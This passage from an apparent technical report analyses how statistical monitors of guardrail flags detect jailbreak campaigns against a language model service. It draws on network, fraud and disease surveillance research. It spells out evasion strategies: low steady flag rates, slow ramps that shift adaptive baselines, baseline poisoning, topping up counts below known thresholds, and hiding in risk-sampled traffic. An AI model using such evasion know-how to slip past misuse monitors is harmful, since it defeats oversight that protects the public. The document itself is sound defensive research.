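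Let δ be the daily excess of flags, measured in standard deviations. For the provider in the example, 20 extra flags a day gives δ = 1. The result depends on γδ², where γ is the ARL.

| As γ grows, γδ² | Average delay | Example with γ = 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| Grows without limit | About (2/δ²) × log(γδ²) | 20 extra flags a day: 8.5 days |
| Settles at a positive number | A fixed share of γ | 1 extra flag a day: 210 days |
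| Shrinks to zero | Almost γ | 1 extra flag every ten days: 343 days |

The boundary lies where δ shrinks like 1/√γ, because random variation in the total grows to about √γ standard deviations over γ days. A campaign that adds less than that over the same period is hard to tell from chance. If δ is exactly 1/√γ, the delay is 56% of γ when γ is large.

Lorden's formula, log(γ)/D, fails here because it assumes that D, the evidence gained per day, stays fixed as γ grows. With one extra flag a day, D is only 0.00125, and the formula gives a delay of about 4,700 days. That is impossible, because a CUSUM with an ARL of 365 days would raise an alarm within a year on average even without a campaign. When a campaign is this small, the sum crosses its threshold mostly because of chance variation.

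If the provider raises its ARL from one year to 100 years, the detection delay for a campaign of 20 extra flags a day roughly doubles, from 8.5 to 17.6 days. But an attacker who cuts the extra flags to a tenth can make the delay 100 times as long.

The 2025 results apply to a signal that the monitor observes continuously. In their 2026 paper, Ramtin and colleagues study separate observations, such as daily counts, where the sum can overshoot its threshold. They prove that the amount of overshoot vanishes as the attack shrinks, at least for normal and exponential data, so the same formulas become exact in the limit. The exponential case covers the gaps between randomly timed flags. For the provider, it gives the same boundary of about one extra flag a day, so timing every flag would not detect a slow campaign any sooner than daily totals do.

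### A cap on the extra flags

A large daily excess soon triggers an alarm, but a tiny one does little damage even if the attacker sustains it for a year. Ramtin and colleagues measure total damage as the daily excess times the average detection delay, and show that the maximum damage grows with √γ.

Their exact formulas turn this into a number for the provider. If the CUSUM alarms when its evidence reaches h, then

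γ = (2/δ²) × (e^h − h − 1)

delay = (2/δ²) × (e^(−h) + h − 1)

For each δ, the first formula gives the threshold h and the second gives the delay. Multiplying the delay by 20δ gives the average number of extra flags before the alarm. With γ = 365, the results are:

| Extra flags a day | Average delay | Extra flags before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 days | 210 |
| 2 | 137 days | 275 |
| 3.5 | 84 days | 293 |
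| 5 | 57 days | 285 |
| 10 | 24 days | 235 |
| 20 | 8.5 days | 170 |
| 40 | 2.8 days | 112 |

The maximum occurs at h = 2.15. The first formula then gives δ² = 2 × 5.435 / 365 = 0.0298, so δ = 0.173, or about 3.5 flags a day. The second formula gives a delay of 2 × 1.266 / 0.0298 = 85 days. The expected total added by a steady campaign is therefore at most about 290 flags. For other values of γ and the standard deviation σ, the cap is about 0.77 × σ × √γ.

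The cap applies to flags, and most prompts that use a good jailbreak aren't flagged. If the guardrail flags one campaign prompt in ten, 290 flags correspond to 2,900 prompts, or about 34 a day for 85 days. If it flags one in 100, they correspond to 29,000 prompts, and if it flags none, the cap doesn't limit the number of prompts.

The expected duration is also an average. By a calculation from the same model, about one in eleven campaigns running at the worst-case rate would last more than twice that long. After the alarm, analysts would still have to find 290 campaign flags among about 34,000.

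### Why a real monitor does worse

The calculation assumes Poisson counts, a frozen baseline that is exactly right, and a matched CUSUM, meaning one designed for the excess that the attacker chooses. The next table shows what happens when some of these conditions change and the attacker picks the most damaging steady rate.

| Monitor | Average extra flags before the alarm |
|---|---|
| Ideal case, ARL of 365 days | 290 |
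| CUSUM designed for 20 extra flags a day | 430 |
| Standard deviation of 40 instead of 20 | 590 |
| ARL of 3,500 days | 910 |
| Standard deviation of 40 and ARL of 3,500 days | 1,820 |

Running several CUSUMs for different campaign sizes would recover part of the loss in the second row, at the price of slightly higher thresholds.

Errors in the baseline are harder to fix. Ninety days of counts determine the normal level only to within about 2 flags a day, and reducing the error to 1 flag would take 400 days. If the provider sets its baseline 3.5 flags too high, a campaign that adds 3.5 flags a day looks exactly like normal traffic. The monitor then alarms only by chance, once a year on average, and the campaign adds about 1,280 flags in that time.

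Splitting the traffic into clusters greatly speeds up the detection of ordinary campaigns but does not lower the cap. With 100 equal clusters, each has a tenth of the standard deviation but needs 100 times the ARL, and the two effects cancel. However, the attacker would need 23 years to reach the cap. An attacker who wanted an average delay of one year could add only about 124 flags to a single cluster, so splitting still helps against attackers with a deadline.

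### A baseline that follows the attacker

Many monitors update their baselines automatically because traffic grows and users' habits change. Suppose the provider's baseline is an EWMA with λ = 0.05, so each day it moves by 5% of the gap between itself and the new count. If an operator raises the daily count by 0.25 flags each day, the gap widens until the baseline rises as fast as the count, which happens when 0.05 × gap = 0.25. The gap therefore settles at 5 flags, a quarter of a standard deviation.

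After a year, the daily count has risen by 91 flags, and the operator has added about 16,700 flags in total. If the alarm limit is 60 flags above the baseline, the provider would get an alarm about every 300 days instead of every 650. An analyst who investigated the alarm would find one high day and no lasting excess. A CUSUM with its reference value 10 flags above the baseline would still tend to fall by 5 a day. A more sensitive CUSUM might detect the gap between the count and the baseline, but the operator could respond by ramping up more slowly.

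By a rough calculation, the ordinary CUSUM with a baseline frozen at 400 would detect the same ramp in about 50 days, after 300 to 400 extra flags. Fitting a trend, as the Farrington method does, can make detection harder, because once the model has fitted the slope, it predicts the ramp and leaves no gap between expected and observed counts.

Harmless traffic can also move the baseline. An operator could spend months sending harmless prompts that the guardrail tends to flag, then replace them with real attacks, and the number of flagged prompts would not change at the switch.

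### ANTIDOTE and the boiling frog

Researchers have tested this kind of poisoning most thoroughly on network traffic. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked and then repaired a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA). The detector learns the main patterns in a week of traffic across a network's links, then flags traffic in the next week that does not fit them. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives the detailed results.

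The data came from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes, which recorded its traffic every five minutes for six months in 2004. The attacker wanted to flood one route without being detected. During the training week, the attacker sent extra traffic, called chaff, along that route, and sent more when traffic was already heavy. This increased the variance on the route, so PCA treated large swings there as normal.

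With clean training data, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. An attacker who could see the whole network raised the miss rate to 38% with the same amount of chaff.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reports that an attacker could evade a PCA-based detector with smaller weekly increases in traffic by poisoning its training data over several weeks. To evade detection half the time after one week of poisoning, the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18%. In a "boiling frog" attack, the attacker increased traffic by 5% a week and reached the same success rate in three weeks. The detector discarded any training data it had flagged as abnormal, but at this pace it rejected only about 5% of the traffic the attacker had added. Letting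 PCA learn more patterns did not help either.

ANTIDOTE, the repaired detector, replaces the variance with the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that stays usable until half the data are corrupt. It also sets its alarm threshold from medians. In the one-week attacks, these changes roughly halved the attacker's success rate. After ten weeks in which traffic grew by 2% a week, the attacker evaded ordinary PCA more than half the time and ANTIDOTE less than a fifth of the time. Faster attacks worked for a few weeks, then became less effective as ANTIDOTE rejected more and more of the chaff. On clean data, ANTIDOTE was only slightly less accurate than PCA.

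These encouraging results have two important limits. The multi-week tests used simulated traffic whose normal pattern never changed, because PCA often performed poorly from week to week on the real data even without an attack. The attackers had also designed their chaff to fool PCA, and Nelson leaves open what the worst attack on ANTIDOTE would be.

Some other detectors may resist slow poisoning better. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found that neural networks that learn continuously from industrial sensor data were comparatively robust.

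A median would keep a few extreme days from distorting the baseline, but it would do little against a long, gradual rise in jailbreak traffic. If the baseline covers 42 days, a campaign that has run for more than 21 of them affects most of the data and shifts the median.

### Attackers who know the alarm rule

The cap of 290 flags assumes a steady campaign. An attacker who can see the counts may do better by adding as much as possible each day without causing an alarm. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assume such an attacker in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. Because this attacker can always avoid detection, the researchers replace the detection rate with a measure of how much damage an undetected attack can do for a given average time between false alarms.

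One of their testbeds is a room-sized water treatment plant. A controller keeps the water's pH close to 7 by switching an acid pump on above 7.05 and off below 6.95. If the pH falls below 5, the acid damages the filters and pipes. The researchers compared a stateless test, which uses only the latest difference between predicted and measured pH, with a stateful one, which accumulates differences over time. They set both to a false alarm probability of 1%.

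Both the stateless and stateful tests detected an attack that faked a high pH reading to keep the pump running, but only the stateful test detected one that kept the pump running after a command to switch off and falsely reported that it had stopped. Across the testbed, simulations and data from a large working control system, the researchers found that stateful tests limited stealthy damage better at the same level of false alarms. Yet most of the earlier studies they reviewed had used stateless tests.

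The same comparison for the provider shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an attacker knows each day's ordinary flag count and can add to it just before midnight.

| Rule | Extra flags a day without an alarm | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 460 | About 60 | About 21,900 |
| CUSUM, reference value 410, threshold 100 | About 10 | About 3,650 |

With the limit of 460, the attacker can keep the daily count just below it indefinitely. Under CUSUM, the attacker can add only 10 flags a day, the gap between the normal level and the reference value, because any excess over the reference value accumulates. Lowering the reference value to 405 would halve this gap, but the threshold would have to rise to about 170 to keep the same ARL.

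Few outsiders could know a provider's flag count this precisely, so these figures are upper bounds. In another respect, the provider is in a weaker position than the water plant, because its users change and a fixed model of their normal behaviour slowly becomes wrong. The plant's operators can trust a fixed model because the chemistry of water does not change from month to month.

### Defences and their costs

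The most direct defence against a moving baseline is a frozen reference period, such as 90 days of counts that the provider has reviewed and does not update. The provider can keep its adaptive baseline for daily alarms and compare each new quarter with the frozen one. The difference between two 90-day totals of about 36,000 flags each has a standard deviation of 268. The ramp of a quarter of a flag per day would add about 1,010 flags in the first quarter, or 3.8 standard deviations. By the last quarter of the year, the total would be more than 25 standard deviations above the reference.

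Combining a fast chart with a slow one adds few chance alarms, but the combination will also react to every lasting change in how people use the service, so somebody has to decide which changes are innocent. A guardrail update also breaks the comparison with the frozen baseline. Even after both versions run side by side for a week, the remaining error of about 12 flags a day is more than three times the excess flags from the most damaging steady campaign. A month would reduce the error to about 5 flags a day, but both guardrails would have to run for that long. If a campaign was already under way during the reference period, the frozen baseline includes it permanently.

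A limit on total drift works without a separate chart. The provider could let its baseline move at most 10 flags from the last approved level and require a person to approve any further change. The ramp would reach that limit in about two months, and the gap would then start to widen. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, a mathematical study of poisoning in a detector that updates its own centre, supports the general idea. It finds that poisoning works well against an unconstrained detector, but suitable constraints can make it "arbitrarily difficult".

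The limit has to be low to be of much use, since an operator who stopped at 10 extra flags a day could still add 3,650 in a year. But traffic growth of 5% a month would reach the limit in two weeks. Applying the limit to the flag rate instead of the count would avoid most of these interruptions. Staff who approve dozens of harmless changes may still stop examining them.

Detection by random audit depends on how many prompts the operator sends and hardly at all on how fast. If reviewers check 5,000 random conversations out of 800,000 each day, every campaign prompt has a one in 160 chance of being selected. Reviewers would find their third unflagged case after about 480 unflagged prompts on average, whether the operator sent them in a week or over several months. In the ordinary traffic of the running example, they would find an unflagged case only once every 200 days, so three in two months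 would be strong evidence of a campaign. For a jailbreak that the guardrail flags one time in ten, this limit is much tighter than the 2,900 prompts that the flag count allows.

This holds only if the selection is random. If the provider reviews only one in 756 of the conversations that look safest, an operator who can stay in that group could send nearly 2,300 prompts before the third find. The provider should therefore keep some random sampling alongside any sampling by risk. Audits are also expensive, so a language model would have to do most of the reading. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would send people about five false reports a day. If it recognised only half of the misuse, the operator could send twice as many prompts before the third find. Audits of single conversations would also miss a harmful task that the operator had split into innocent-looking pieces.

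Keeping the alarm thresholds secret has little downside but also does little against a steady campaign. In the table of delays, any rate from 2 to 5 extra flags a day produces between 275 and 293 flags before the alarm, so an attacker who guesses the ARL badly loses almost nothing. Secrecy matters more against someone trying to top up the count each day, because they need to know both the rule and the current total. The provider can make that harder by not telling users when it has flagged a prompt. However, outside experts cannot check a monitor without knowing its settings, and an insider can leak them. It would be unwise to rely on a monitor that works only while its thresholds stay secret.

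Improving the classifiers lowers the cap. If the guardrail flagged two campaign prompts in ten instead of one, the 290 flags would correspond to 1,450 prompts instead of 2,900. Removing false positives helps even more. The second check described earlier, which reduces the 400 daily flags to about 9.5, would also reduce the standard deviation from 20 to about 3. If that check caught 78% of the campaign's flags, the cap would fall to about 45 confirmed flags, or 580 prompts. If it wrongly confirmed 10% of the harmless flags instead of 1%, the cap would be about 1,260 prompts. Each improvement takes computing time and changes the normal flag count, so the provider has to measure its baseline again. A patient operator can start a campaign during that period so that its flags become part of the new baseline.

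## What fraud, network and disease monitoring have shown

Network engineers, banks and health agencies monitored streams of counts for signs of trouble long before language models existed. Their experience is the best available guide to how a jailbreak monitor would perform, but the fields differ in what they count and how people find out whether an alarm was right.

| Field | What the monitor counts | How people learn the truth | Time between observations |
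|---|---|---|---|
| Connection floods | Connections opened but never completed | The server slows down or stops | Milliseconds to seconds |
| Port scans | Failed connections from one address | Mostly by inference from the same failures | One connection |
| Payment fraud | Suspicious payments | The cardholder disputes the payment, often weeks later | One payment |
| Disease outbreaks | Reported cases | A laboratory test, days or weeks later | A day or a week |
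| Jailbreak campaigns | Guardrail flags | A reviewer's judgement, if anyone looks | An hour or a day |

### Floods of half-open connections

A computer opens an internet connection by sending a packet called a SYN. The server replies and reserves memory while it waits for a confirmation, typically for up to 75 seconds. In a SYN flood, an attacker sends many SYNs from false addresses and never confirms. The half-open connections fill the server's memory, so real users can't connect.

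In *Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks*, Wang, Zhang and Shin built a detector that relies on normal connections closing after they open, usually with a packet called a FIN. Every 20 seconds, the detector subtracts the number of closing packets from the number of opening packets and divides the difference by the average number of closing packets. In normal traffic, the result stays near zero at any hour and on a network of any size, so the detector hardly needs a baseline. A CUSUM then adds up the amounts by which the results exceed an allowance.

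The researchers added ten-minute floods to traffic recorded at the University of North Carolina. The following results are for a monitor at the edge of the flood's source network, set to an allowance of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.6.

| Flood, SYNs a second | Floods detected | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 70% | 8.1 minutes |
| 35 | 100% | 5.8 minutes |
| 40 | 100% | 3.1 minutes |
| 60 | 100% | 1 minute |
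| 100 | 100% | 20 seconds |

Only the excess over the allowance accumulates, so a flood of 40 SYNs a second takes about half as long to detect as one of 35. Below about 33, detection becomes unreliable. An attacker can exploit this by spreading the flood across many networks. Overwhelming a well-protected server takes about 14,000 SYNs a second, and if they come from more than 400 networks of this size, each contributes less than 35. Spreading the flood doesn't help against a monitor next to the victim, because the whole flood arrives there. That monitor detected 500 SYNs a second within one 20-second period.

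A language model provider is in the position of the victim's monitor, since every account's traffic reaches it.

The monitor raised no false alarms on six recordings of normal traffic, but the recordings covered less than four hours in total. A monitor that averaged one false alarm every hour and a half would still have had about a 7% chance of raising none in that time.

*Application of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks* (Siris and Papagalou, 2004) compared CUSUM with a simpler method to test whether CUSUM's added complexity was worthwhile. The simpler method raised an alarm when the number of SYN packets exceeded its recent average by 50% in four consecutive ten-second intervals. Siris and Papagalou added about eight artificial attacks to each 11-hour recording.

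| | Simple threshold | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks (250% above normal): false share of alarms | 0% | 0% |
| Strong attacks: mean delay | 30 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Weak attacks (50% above normal): false share of alarms | 32% | Under 9% |

Both rules detected every attack, but CUSUM's delay rose to 103 seconds for the weak ones. CUSUM has a clear advantage only for weak attacks, as theory predicts.

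However, the share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how often attacks happen. If each attack counts as one alarm, a 9% share means roughly 0.8 false alarms in 11 hours. With one attack a month instead of eight a day, the same monitor would produce about 52 false alarms for each real one. A provider that tests its monitor on traffic full of planted campaigns would also get a misleadingly low share of false alarms.

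### Adaptive methods and a real attack

In *A Novel Approach to Detection of Intrusions in Computer Networks*, Tartakovsky, Rozovskii and colleagues (2006) designed a detector for attacks whose type and size are unknown in advance. It sorts packets by type and size and runs a separate CUSUM on each group. Each CUSUM compares the latest count with the normal level and with a running estimate of the level under attack. An alarm in any group counts as an alarm for the network.

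In a simulated network of 100 machines, the attacker's share of traffic rose steadily from under 1% to 20% over a minute. The researchers give a detection delay for only one run, in which the alarm came after 35 seconds, when the share would have been about 12%. They also thinned a recorded SYN flood from a 1998 US government test until it was invisible on a plot. Their method detected it at least 200 seconds before an EWMA and a simple adaptive threshold did. The size of this advantage is uncertain because it comes from a single attack, on which the researchers had tuned a setting of their own method.

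The grouping addresses a problem that internet providers know well. A flood that fills one customer's link may barely change the provider's total traffic. Tartakovsky and colleagues cite a company whose provider had not noticed a flood in January 2002 and took more than two hours to act on it. Splitting a language model provider's flags by topic serves the same purpose.

Their system also updates its baseline of normal traffic when staff report that an alarm was false. This is riskier for a language model provider, because an analyst who wrongly dismisses an alarm would add the jailbreak campaign's traffic to the baseline.

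*Efficient Computer Network Anomaly Detection by Changepoint Detection Methods* (Tartakovsky, Polunchenko and Sokolov, 2012) gives the clearest comparison between the false alarm rate a detector was designed to have and the rate it had on real traffic. The paper uses a recording of a real SYN flood against a chat server at the University of Michigan. The monitor counted attempted connections every 20 milliseconds. The flood raised the average count from 1,669 to 1,888, an increase of 1.9 standard deviations, and nearly doubled the spread.

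The researchers set their thresholds for an ARL of 500 counts, or ten seconds. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule detected the flood after 7 counts, or 0.14 seconds, and CUSUM after 10 counts, or 0.21 seconds. The three-count difference could easily be chance, since there was only one attack. Both rules gave about seven false alarms per 1,000 counts, although the thresholds were set to allow two. The simulation used to set the thresholds treated successive counts as independent, and correlation in the real traffic probably explains much of the excess.

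At that rate, the monitor would raise about 30,000 false alarms a day. The researchers accept this because they intend the alarm to trigger a second detector, which looks for the frequency patterns of known attacks and is too slow to run on all traffic. A provider could similarly use a sensitive alarm, based on counts that take little compute, to start an automated review of the affected conversations. People would see only the cases the review did not dismiss.

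Detection would be much slower for a provider that uses daily counts. The same performance would mean a delay of seven to ten days and a false alarm about every 143 days. The provider would also find it harder to measure its false alarm rate. The Michigan recording contains about 27,500 counts from the nine minutes before the attack, and a provider would need 75 years to collect as many daily totals.

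Two other differences matter more. First, a server can determine with certainty whether a connection is half-open, but deciding whether a conversation is harmful takes judgement, and the judge's errors can change from month to month. Second, a flood has to be large to work, and more damaging floods leave more half-open connections to count, whereas a jailbreak campaign can do harm at any size and produces fewer flags when the jailbreak is better.

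### Port scans

A port scan is a search for computers that will accept a connection, often as the first step in a break-in. Scanners do not know which addresses are in use, so most of their attempts fail. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004), in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, used this pattern to test whether each remote address has belonged to a scanner from the start, rather than to look for a change point. The test stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way.

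The researchers assumed that an ordinary visitor succeeds in 80% of first attempts to reach a computer and a scanner in 20%. The test works as follows:

1. Each address starts with a score of 1.
2. A failed attempt is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely from a scanner, so it multiplies the score by 4. A successful attempt divides the score by 4.
3. For 99% detection and 1% false positives, the test declares a scanner when the score reaches 0.99/0.01 = 99.
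4. It declares the address harmless when the score falls to 1/99.

Three failures in a row give a score of 64 and four give 256, so the test needs at least four attempts. In theory, it needs an average of 5.4 attempts for a scanner.

The researchers ran it on a day of connection logs from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and compared it with two widely used systems, Bro and Snort. Bro raised an alarm when an address had tried to connect to 20 computers, though for some services it counted only failed attempts. Snort raised an alarm when an address had tried five computers within a minute.

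| | Sequential test | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners caught | 96.0% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
| Correct share of alarms | 96.3% | 100% | 61.5% |
| Mean number of computers tried before the alarm | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

The first row overstates the sequential test's accuracy. Nobody knew which addresses belonged to scanners, so the researchers classified most of them by their share of failed connections, which is also what the test measures. They call their argument "nearly circular". Of the 813 scanners in the comparison, 692 were labelled on this basis alone. A more independent check used addresses that Bro had identified from the known code of web worms. The test detected 27 of 32 at the Berkeley laboratory and 45 of 51 at a second site. For the others, there were too few connections for the test to reach a decision.

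Evaluating a jailbreak monitor can be circular in the same way. If a provider defines misuse as whatever its guardrail flags, the guardrail will appear to catch all misuse.

At the Berkeley laboratory, the test wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 harmless addresses, or 1.2%. Of these, 29 were search engine crawlers or proxies, which relay traffic for many people. Crawlers and proxies do make many failed connections, so raising the threshold would reduce these errors less than it would reduce errors due to chance.

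A provider could build a similar test for accounts by counting refusals instead of failed connections, since someone searching for a bypass gets many more refusals than an ordinary user. But in the laboratory's data, 83% of the addresses with enough connections to judge were hostile, compared with one conversation in 100,000 in the running example. With the same 1.2% error rate, a provider would wrongly accuse nearly 1,200 of every 100,000 harmless users.

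The provider could reduce chance errors with few extra observations. Under the test's assumptions, a threshold a thousand times stricter requires nine failures in a row instead of four. The remaining false alarms would come from people whose harmless work often triggers refusals, such as safety testers and crime novelists.

Jailbreakers would find it easier to evade this kind of test than port scanners do. Jung and colleagues point out that a scanner who alternates between working and dead addresses would never reach either threshold. The scanner must first find some working addresses, though, while anyone can write a harmless prompt. Jung and colleagues also left out scans split among several source addresses, which are the equivalent of a campaign spread over many accounts.

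The meaning of a failure can change too. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, reexamined scan detection because many networks now add and remove computers and services all the time. A visitor may fail to connect simply because a service has moved. The meaning of a refusal changes as well, because each new version of a model refuses a different set of requests.

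The port scan study also contains some rare evidence from daily operations at the Berkeley laboratory, which had for years automatically blocked addresses that Bro identified as scanners. Its staff reported that when blocking failed, an attacker usually broke into a machine within a few hours, compared with days to weeks when it worked. The comparison is informal, but it suggests that even a crude limit can be useful if a fast response follows. The sequential test detected scanners better, but it found nearly 14,000 hostile addresses in a day, many of them infected with worms, and the laboratory's blocking system could not handle thousands a day.

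### Payment fraud

Jailbreaking resembles payment fraud more than it resembles network floods, because in both cases a few dishonest users are mixed in with many honest ones, and the dishonest ones adapt. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, observe that criminals change their methods once they learn a detection method is in use. But new criminals keep arriving who do not know what has failed, so the old detection methods remain useful alongside the new ones. A provider should likewise expect people to keep trying old jailbreaks after it has blocked them.

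Banks also have trouble learning which payments were fraudulent. Investigators check only a small number of the most suspicious payments, and they know the answer within days. For the rest, the bank waits to see whether the cardholder complains. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, studied this problem with an industrial partner, using more than 75 million card transactions from three years. They found that training one model on the investigated payments and another on the labels that arrive later, then combining their scores, worked better than training a single model on everything. The investigated payments are recent and informative but few and unrepresentative, and in a single model the much larger set of older labels would outweigh them.

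Late labels can also hide a rise. Suppose a bank suffers 100 frauds a week and hears about 30 of them within the first week (invented figures). If fraud doubles, the bank will know of 60 cases at the end of that week. This looks like a fall from the usual final total of 100, but it is double the number the bank normally knows about at that stage. A provider whose reviewers work through a backlog would likewise have to compare each week's confirmed cases with the number confirmed for earlier weeks at the same age.

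Fraud detection differs from jailbreak detection mainly because fraud victims can see the fraud on their bank statements. If a bank's detector starts missing a new kind of fraud, the bank learns of the failure within weeks or months, when customers dispute the charges. A successful jailbreak rarely leads to a complaint, so the provider has to look for missed jailbreaks itself, through random audits or a second judge.

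### Disease outbreaks

Of the three fields, disease surveillance has the statistical problem most like the provider's. Health agencies monitor many series of daily or weekly counts with seasonal patterns, trends and overdispersion. Outbreaks often begin with a gradual rise in cases, much as use of a jailbreak rises when it spreads from person to person. Methods for setting a baseline, such as Farrington's, therefore transfer fairly well.

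Measuring how many outbreaks such a system catches is harder, because nobody has a complete list of them. To compare detection methods, Enki and colleagues built test data from about twenty years of weekly counts for more than 2,000 diseases. They separated each series into ordinary cases and outbreak cases, shifted one part by a year and recombined them. The resulting series had realistic seasons and outbreaks, and the researchers knew where each outbreak was. Two newer methods performed about equally well, and both did better than the original Farrington method.

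This is stronger evidence than a test with artificial steps, because real outbreaks have irregular shapes. But somebody had to decide which past cases belonged to outbreaks, so an outbreak too small or gradual to stand out would have stayed in the baseline. The test also assumes that outbreaks do not depend on the background they are moved into. A provider could not assume this if it moved an old jailbreak campaign into this month's traffic, because the current model might refuse the old prompts.

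Google Flu Trends estimated the level of influenza in the United States from people's search queries. In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) report that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suggest that this was partly because Google's changes to its search service changed what people searched for. A provider that redesigns its chat product could shift its flag counts in the same way.

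Health agencies have two further advantages. Laboratories can confirm cases with tests whose error rates stay fairly stable, and a virus does not deliberately adapt to stay below an alarm threshold. People may report an illness late, but they rarely try to disguise it. An evaluation that uses outbreaks nobody is trying to hide therefore gives an optimistic estimate of how well a method would detect a deliberate jailbreak campaign. It is a more reasonable guide to detecting a jailbreak that spreads among curious users.

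### Good results in tests, few systems in use

The strongest evidence against the whole approach comes from network security. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, examined anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and report departures from it. They found a "striking gap" between the number of published methods and the number in use. Paxson had also worked on the port scan test, so he was not hostile to statistical detection.

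They attribute this to differences between intrusion detection and the tasks at which machine learning succeeds. In intrusion detection, mistakes have serious consequences, normal traffic varies enormously and realistic test data are scarce. A detector can also show that something is unusual, but an operator needs to know whether it is an attack, a problem they call the semantic gap. Sæmundsson, in *Anomaly Detection Beyond the Research Setting*, likewise found that after almost three decades of promising research, few organisations had successfully put such systems into operation.

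Poor testing explains part of the gap. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, re-examined classifiers that label individual network connections as attacks or harmless. Earlier studies had usually shuffled all the connections and set some aside for testing. One attack produces thousands of similar connections, so the training data contained connections much like those in the test data. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.997 when tested this way on a popular 2017 dataset. When Campos kept each attack campaign entirely in either the training data or the test data, the best score fell to 0.596, and that classifier missed more than half of the attack connections.

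Classifiers also did worse on traffic from another network. One trained on the 2017 data caught 68% of attack connections in a similar dataset from 2018, and another type caught only 24%, even though both datasets contained largely the same kinds of attack. A jailbreak detector that did well on shuffled prompts or on another company's traffic may therefore do worse on a provider's live traffic.

The same study also has evidence that partly counters the critics. Other researchers had corrected errors in how the 2017 dataset's connections were divided and labelled. On the corrected version, with whole campaigns still held out, the best F1 score was 0.949, so much of the apparent failure to generalise may have come from bad data. Rare attacks remained difficult to detect, and the test attacks still came from the same artificial network as the training ones.

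Another reply is that the criticism applies less to monitors with a narrow purpose. The SYN flood and port scan detectors each count one kind of event that an attack is bound to produce, rather than searching for whatever is unusual, so an operator who gets an alarm knows what to look for. The Berkeley laboratory's years of automatic blocking show that such a monitor can work in practice.

A count of guardrail flags falls between these two cases. A flag means more than a statistical anomaly because the guardrail's designers trained it on specific kinds of harm. But a jailbreak campaign may not produce flags, and about 98% of the flags in the running example are false. The semantic gap is narrower for a clearly defined stream, such as near-copies of one refused prompt, than for the total flag count. After an alarm from that stream, an analyst can read the prompts and tell within minutes whether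 they contain a jailbreak.

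## Testing the monitor and acting on an alarm

A provider can test its monitor before relying on it by planting campaigns in old traffic and replaying it. The tester chooses when each planted campaign starts, so they can measure exactly how long the monitor takes to detect it. With a real campaign, the provider usually has to guess the starting date.

### Replaying traffic with planted campaigns

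A test could work as follows:

1. Choose a past period, such as the last twelve months. Set the baseline, clusters and thresholds using only older data, then freeze the thresholds and the rules for updating the baseline.
2. Replay the period without any planted campaigns and count the alarms.
3. Replay it many times with a burst, step or ramp of known size, starting on a random day. Include some campaigns that are probably too small to detect.
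4. Plant whole conversations instead of adding numbers to the flag count, so that the test also covers the guardrail and the clustering.
5. On each simulated day, give the monitor only the information it would have had then. A label that a reviewer added two weeks later has to arrive two weeks later in the replay too.
6. For each campaign, record the delay, whether the monitor missed it within a set time, and how many harmful answers the model gave before the alarm.

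If the monitor misses a ramp and someone lowers the threshold in response, the provider needs fresh data to test the new setting.

A replay without alarms is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. A CUSUM with an ARL of 930 days has a 68% chance of raising no false alarm in a year, and a year without one is also compatible with an ARL as short as 122 days. Testing many streams together gives a better estimate of the false alarm rate. With 500 streams and an ARL of 3,500 days each, the provider would expect about 52 false alarms in a year, so it would easily notice if the true rate were twice as high. Analysts still have to investigate these alarms, since some may come from real campaigns that nobody noticed at the time.

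CUSUM takes 10.4 days on average to detect a step of 20 extra flags a day, but the delay varies widely. By a rough calculation, half of such campaigns would trigger an alarm within about nine days, while one in ten would go undetected for about 18 days or longer.

Delay is also an incomplete measure of harm. The next table uses the average delays given earlier for the same CUSUM.

| Planted campaign | Mean delay | Extra flags before the alarm |
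|---|---|---|
| Step of 10 flags a day | 38 days | 380 |
| Step of 20 flags a day | 10.4 days | 208 |
| Step of 40 flags a day | 4 days | 160 |
| Ramp that grows by 2 flags a day | About 14 days | About 210 |

The ramp takes longer to detect than the step of 20 but produces about the same number of flags before the alarm. The smallest step produces the most. If the guardrail flags one campaign prompt in ten, about 3,800 campaign prompts would arrive before the alarm for the smallest step and 1,600 for the largest.

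To test the monitor on a burst, the tester should plant an automated search for a bypass and then a series of requests that pass the guardrail, because most of the harm comes after the search has succeeded. An alarm on the first day does little good if the provider takes a month to find the bypass.

The number of planted campaigns limits what the test can show. If the monitor catches all of 100 independent campaigns, its true miss rate could still be about 3%. Campaigns planted a day apart run through almost the same background traffic, so a year of data provides far fewer than 365 independent trials.

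### Tests that are too easy

Shuffled data made the network classifiers that Campos re-examined look far too accurate, and it does the same for prompt detectors. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports 100% accuracy on test prompts that were a random 10% of the training pool and shared its templates. When the researchers withheld three types of attack from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%.

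*Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a production system for AI agents, prevents this with a rule that keeps near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign in the same part of the data. A provider should also divide its data by date, since its monitor will always run on traffic newer than its settings.

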